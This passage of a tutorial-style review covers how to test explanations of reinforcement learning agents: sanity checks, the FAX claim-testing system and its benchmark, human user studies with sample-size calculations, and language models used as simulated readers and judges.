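Testing the method on an untrained policy would have revealed that problem. If a method gives much the same explanation for a trained agent and for one with random weights, the explanation cannot depend on what the agent learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier on random labels. The classifier did no better than chance, yet many explanation methods still produced sensible-looking heat maps of a handwritten zero.

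*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compared heat maps for trained Atari agents with maps for the same networks with randomised weights. For most of the methods, the maps changed when the weights were randomised. The result for one method, LIME, depended on the similarity measure. Its maps had changed according to two measures but were still very similar according to a third, probably because LIME divides the screen into the same patches each time. Using several measures is therefore safer.

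Another control is to remove one input and retrain the agent. A delivery robot trained without lamp readings cannot be using the lamp. If the method still cites the lamp, its explanation is based on the logs or on common assumptions. Retraining can also change other behaviour, so the new explanation may differ from the old one in other ways.

The trivial baseline should suit the test. If the test is to predict logged actions, the baseline is to guess the most common action every time. If the test is to predict the effect of a change, the baseline is often to guess that the agent will carry on as before. For feature rankings, the baseline can be to give every agent the same ranking.

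### Testing each claim before the user sees it

Language models make these checks more urgent because they can turn a doubtful heat map into a confident paragraph. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a program called Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX) that tests its own draft before answering. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's question and decides which explanation tools to call.
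2. It writes a draft from their results.
3. It splits the draft into separate claims and notes whether each rests on a direct test, on a less reliable tool or on the model's own assumptions.
4. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests whose results could contradict the claim.
5. The program edits the situation, runs the agent's policy on the edited version and records the action.
6. The language model labels each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
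7. It writes the final answer, keeping corroborated claims and rewriting or dropping refuted ones. It leaves out inconclusive claims or states them with doubt.

The drafting stage can use SHAP and the HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The testing stage can use only tools that run the policy itself, which are the situation editor and a search for small changes that alter the action.

Suppose the draft explanation for the delivery robot is "It took the short route because the lamp was on and the battery was full, and because it wanted to save time." Switching the lamp off doesn't change the route but draining the battery does, so the explanation should drop the lamp and keep the battery. Editing the readings can't test whether the robot wanted to save time, so the final answer should not state that as fact.

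The tested answer is now true but incomplete, because the draft contained no claim about the door. Testing the draft's claims would not reveal the door, though the search for small changes might. FAX could also reject a true claim when a backup cause would produce the same action, since it is instructed to count an unchanged action as evidence against the feature.

### What the FAX benchmark measured

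Kim and colleagues tested FAX on their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which uses the game Crafter and three agents with different habits. One looks for diamonds, one collects as many items as it can, and one avoids attacking monsters. The agents can take the same action for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain all three. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a situation and a question such as "When will the model sleep?"

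To score an explanation, another language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim, an edit to the situation and the action the agent should then take. The program makes the edit and runs the agent. Faithfulness is the share of predictions that match the agent's action. A language model also rated how informative and fluent each explanation was.

| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
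|---|---|---|---|
| Raw results from the tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the testing stage | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The untested explanations were as fluent as FAX's and much less faithful. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft did not help.

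The scoring model writes different predictions each time, so the fairest comparison between FAX and reflection uses scores from the same run. Kim and colleagues scored the reflection version in a separate run that also included the same FAX explanations and the unrevised drafts. The results were slightly less favourable to FAX than those in the table. FAX scored 0.40, while the reflection version and the unrevised drafts both scored 0.18. FAX scored higher than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap was 0.16 to 0.28. With a smaller scoring model, FAX's score fell to 0.28, but the next best method scored 0.17.

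Checking the claims may not have produced the whole gain. FAX's tests also produce extra facts about the agent, which the final explanation can include. The scoring model might then base its predictions on edits whose results are already in the explanation. Kim and colleagues gave such copied predictions less weight in another part of the study, but they describe no similar rule for Crafter. The best control would be a version that makes as many extra queries without aiming them at particular claims, which they acknowledge they did not try.

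The tests also depend on what each explanation claims, and a few simple claims may be easier to get right than a full account of the agent. A score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements were true. The scores would be easier to compare if every method were tested on the same edited situations, and if the paper had also reported a score for simply guessing that the edit does not change the action.

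All the reinforcement learning results come from one game, and one family of language models both wrote and scored the explanations. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped people predict the agents' behaviour. FAX also takes a lot of computation, using about 38,700 tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) per question, compared with 14,900 without the testing stage and 6,000 for the simpler program with tools.

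The part of the study that discounted copied predictions used ordinary classifiers for diabetes, reoffending and credit, where guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, higher than FAX's 0.70, apparently because it could guess what a sensible classifier would do. Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature, such as blood glucose for diabetes. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the score of the language model without tools fell to either 0.68 (according to the paper's text) or 0.60 (according to its table). These results show why a benchmark needs agents that behave unexpectedly.

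### A checklist for accepting an explanation

1. **Write down what would prove it wrong.** Name a change and the action that should follow. If nobody can do this, reject the explanation.
2. **Compare it with a trivial rule.** Use episodes that played no part in building it, and look separately at the cases where rival explanations disagree. Reject it if it does no better than the trivial rule.
3. **If it describes the whole policy, let it act.** Compare its actions and return with the agent's, in ordinary episodes and in changed ones. A return that is clearly higher or lower means that something is missing or wrong.
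4. **Change each cause it names.** Also change something it says is irrelevant. Before dropping a cause that seems to have no effect, check for a backup by changing other features with it.
5. **Try the method on a different agent.** Use an untrained policy or an agent retrained without the feature in question. If the explanation stays the same when it should not, reject it.
6. **Look for evidence from planted causes.** The method should have found known causes in similar agents without also naming decoys. If there is no such evidence, rely only on claims that have passed a direct test.
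7. **Limit the claim to what the tests covered.** Record the version of the policy and the situations tested, and repeat the tests after any retraining.

Step 3 is optional for an explanation of a single decision. If only some of the explanation's claims fail, the others can stay, but the shortened version needs to be tested again because it may no longer account for the action.

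## Testing whether people understand the agent better

An explanation can pass every check against the agent without helping people understand the agent. A printout of the delivery robot's whole network would be accurate, but nobody could use it to predict a route. People can also be satisfied with a false explanation. An owner might be happy to hear that the robot "takes the short route whenever the way is clear", even if the robot chooses its route based on the lamp and sometimes heads for a closed door.

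Finding out whether explanations help people understand an agent requires tests on people, which are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, of which only 16 included a user study.

### What to ask people

Researchers can set a task with a right answer or ask for opinions.

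| Measure | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict what the agent will do | Knowing the task may be enough to guess |
| Goal | Pick the agent's goal from a list | Someone must train an agent for each goal |
| Effect of a change | Say what change would alter the action | Some explanations contain the answer |
| Finding a fault | Say whether the agent has a fault, and which | People may start to suspect every agent |
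| Choosing an agent | Say which of two agents is better | Guessing is right half the time |
| Teamwork | Complete a task with the agent | A team can succeed without explanations |
| Ratings | Rate satisfaction, understanding or trust | People may like an explanation that taught them nothing |

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on ratings. Ratings show which explanation people prefer, not whether it helps them do anything. They may also depend on who answers and the wording of the questions, which makes studies hard to reproduce. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure "actionability", which they define as "the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour".

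That definition is too broad, because false explanations also change behaviour. An owner who wrongly believes the robot checks the door may stop watching it. The tasks Gyevnar and Towers propose are better than their definition, since most of them measure whether people's answers are correct.

They would still collect ratings, partly because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike. Comparing confidence with accuracy also shows whether an explanation has made people confident in false beliefs. Trust needs particular care because more trust is not always better. For example, a good explanation of the lamp-reading robot should lower its owner's trust.

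The task given to participants should match the explanation's purpose. Predicting the next action is easy to score, but it is a poor test of whether people understand an agent that takes hundreds of steps to reach its goal. Predicting the goal covers the whole episode but may not test whether people understand why the agent made a particular move. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking about sub-goals as a compromise, although researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal.

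### When ratings and performance disagree

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people moments from the game, each with one of four types of explanation, and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions per type. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

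| Explanation | Correct goal | Ease of finding the goal (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. The reward forecast had the lowest ratings but the second-best accuracy. Most of its advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. People identified that agent's goal 50.5% of the time, and their accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%.

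Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Of the 48 answers people felt very confident about after reading the sentence, only 21% were right. The video was an exception, with accuracy rising from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Even so, confidence cannot show which type of explanation works best.

The video may have won simply because it showed the agent playing. A group that saw randomly chosen clips would have tested this.

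*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones. People practised chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. One group received no explanations, a second received empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third received useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

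The useful explanations led to better scores than the empty ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly better scores than no explanation. Satisfaction and perceived explanatory power did not differ significantly between the useful and empty explanations, though with only about 30 people per group giving ratings, the study could have missed a difference. The researchers also discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes before comparing scores, which may have removed different kinds of people from each group. Finally, the study measured how well people learned chess, not how well they understood the program.

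Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a wider gap between confidence and accuracy. They asked 28 people to predict a language model's answers to yes/no questions, before and after reading its explanation of its answer to a related question. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each phase, that is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Some people changed a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the answer they were predicting.

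Ratings and performance can also improve together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered more prediction questions correctly with the new explanations than with an earlier method's, and rated the new ones higher. But ratings alone don't show whether performance improved too. For example, eight experts gave Zhang and colleagues' causal graphs high marks, but without the experts' prediction scores, those marks are weak evidence that the graphs helped them understand the agent.

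### Designing the test

Suppose a program explains the lamp-reading robot as follows: "It takes the short route when the lamp is on and the battery is full." A fair test of whether this helps people could work as follows:

1. Choose the main measure, the comparison and the rules for excluding people before collecting any answers.
2. Check that people understand the task, then assign them at random to receive no explanation, an empty explanation or the program's explanation.
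3. Within each group, give half the people the lamp-reading robot and the other half a healthy robot that reads the door, with the program's explanation of whichever robot they have.
4. Show everyone with the same robot the same practice trips.
5. Hide the explanations and ask for predictions on new trips, including some where the lamp is wrong.
6. Ask whether the robot has a fault and what it is, then collect the ratings.

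Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group without explanations, because people may do well just by watching the agent or using common sense. Another group could get an empty explanation, such as "The robot took the route it expected to be best." This takes some time to read and sounds like an explanation, so comparing this group with one that gets real explanations would help show whether people benefit from the content or just from receiving an explanation.

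Testing people on new situations prevents them from repeating what they have read. It also lets the explanation mention the action it explains, which would give away the answer if the test used the same situation.

The planted fault helps the test distinguish knowledge of the robot from knowledge of the task. Someone who wrongly assumes that the robot checks the door will mispredict its route only when the battery is full and the lamp is wrong, which happens on 4% of ordinary trips. The test therefore needs a much higher proportion of these trips than ordinary use, and a separate score for them.

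Including a healthy robot as well as a faulty one tests whether people can tell them apart. If the explanation raises the share of people who report a fault from 30% to 70% for both robots, it has made people more suspicious but no better at telling which robot is faulty.

The participants should resemble the intended readers. Online workers can test an explanation meant for passengers, but engineers should test one meant for debugging. Towers and colleagues would also add attention checks, describe each type of explanation more clearly and ask more questions about each, because with only four answers per person, a careless mistake easily distorts the results.

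### How many people

Suppose each person makes one prediction, and we want to detect a rise in correct predictions from 60% to 75%. The usual approximation for the number of people per group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. A two-sided test at the 5% level gives $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, gives $z_\beta = 0.84$. Then

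$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.24 + 0.1875)}{0.15^2} \approx 149$$

So the test needs about 150 people per group. With 30 per group, it would miss a real improvement of this size about three times out of four. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500 people per group, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

Comparing all three groups with one another makes a false positive more likely. Dividing the 5% significance level by three corrects for this, but each group then needs about 200 people. If the researchers expect to exclude a fifth of the participants, they need to recruit about 190 people to end up with 150.

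Asking more questions reduces the number of people needed, but ten answers from one person are worth less than one answer from each of ten people. If each person answers $m$ questions, and the answers of the same person have a correlation of $r$, the required number is multiplied by

$$\frac{1 + (m-1)r}{m}$$

If each person answers ten questions and the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2, the study needs 0.28 times as many people as it would with one question each, so 42 people per group are enough to compare two groups. Treating all the answers as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft II study had only 30 people per group, but each made eight predictions.

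### Language models as readers

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models in place of human participants. A model can act as a reader, using an explanation to predict the agent's behavior, or as a judge, grading the explanation directly.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models predict agents without being given any explanation of them, in *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*. They gave four models the recent situations, actions and rewards of agents in seven control tasks. In about 2,000 queries, the models had to predict the next action or how the situation would change, infer the previous action, or judge a proposed one.

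In Mountain Car, the models predicted actions with over 75% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing among the three actions. Guessing is a weak baseline because the car has to accelerate in the same direction for many steps, so repeating the last action might do nearly as well as the models. Accuracy was lower in harder tasks, such as swinging up a two-part arm or moving a block with a robot gripper. Making the history longer helped at first, but very long histories sometimes made predictions worse.

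GPT-4o, the best of these models, is now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. One type of error on Mountain Car matters more for automatic scoring. Near the end of an episode, the agent kept accelerating to the right, but the models often predicted a push to the left to avoid overshooting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models predict what a sensible agent would do. A reader that does this would predict good agents well without an explanation, but would do badly on agents with planted faults.

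Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found similar behaviour when language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers. Half the test cases were classifier errors, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, models that saw only the task and the class names scored above 70%, so they predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Giving the models explanations as well did little to raise their scores.

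Replacing the class names with codes such as "Class_1" stopped the models from solving the task directly, but created another shortcut. The best-scoring explanation only gave the class name for each code and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. These experiments used models with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might use explanations better.

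### Language models as judges

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues had three language models grade explanations of a lunar lander's actions on a scale from 0 to 2, separately for soundness (correct reasoning about the lander) and fidelity (citing the features that an attribution method had ranked highest). The models' majority grade matched the experts' grade 76% of the time for soundness and 72% for fidelity.

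These figures are less impressive than they look. The experts gave 148 of the 198 explanations full marks for soundness, so a judge that gave every explanation full marks would have matched them 75% of the time. For fidelity, it would have matched them 71% of the time. A measure of agreement that corrects for chance, weighted kappa, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, where 1 is perfect. (The paper's abstract gives 0.77, which does not match its detailed results.)

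The judges caught 25 of the 38 unsound explanations but recognised only one of the 12 borderline ones. They tended to give full marks to fluent explanations that were partly right and otherwise vague. When the researchers added explanations with deliberate errors, the share of unsound ones caught rose from 66% to 80%. If the judges graded the original 38 as before, they caught about 51 of the 57 added ones, so the deliberate errors were easier to spot than the natural ones.

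The judges were better at comparing the models that had written the explanations. Their average grades ranked these models much as the experts' did (correlations of 0.82 and 0.77), so the judges are more useful for comparing methods than for approving individual explanations. But even perfect agreement with experts would not show that a reader understands the agent. The fidelity grade also depends on the attribution method, so an explanation would get a higher grade for repeating that method's mistakes.

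Fluency may matter less when a model is asked to predict behaviour. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting the evidence in more fluent language improved a language model's predictions of another model's answers only very slightly. Plain template sentences that quoted the relevant evidence helped much more.

### Do the stand-ins answer like people?

Hong and Roth also gave their prediction task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The human test covered only some of the questions and explanations, so the models' gains are not directly comparable with people's. On the questions people answered, the models' predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random yes/no answers.

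Part of the weaker model's gain may come from answering more often. Without explanations, it scored 40.5% on one type of question, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often declined to answer.

Evidence from other tasks is also discouraging. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared 30 people with participants simulated by GPT-4o. They found that the model did not reproduce people's behaviour accurately because it showed signs of bias and a lack of depth.

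For automatic scoring, it makes sense to have a language model predict the agent's actions and check the predictions by running the policy, as Kim and colleagues did for FAX. The score should be how much better the model predicts with the explanation than without it. Poché and colleagues also recommend including many of the system's errors, using several models as readers, and adding a control that only leaks the answer. Lu and colleagues want experts to check a model's reasoning before non-specialists see it.

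Developers can use such scores to discard weak explanations before recruiting people. Researchers would need to have people and models answer the same questions about the same agents before using the scores to estimate how much explanations help human readers. A more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for people, because it may predict the agent well without an explanation that a person would need.
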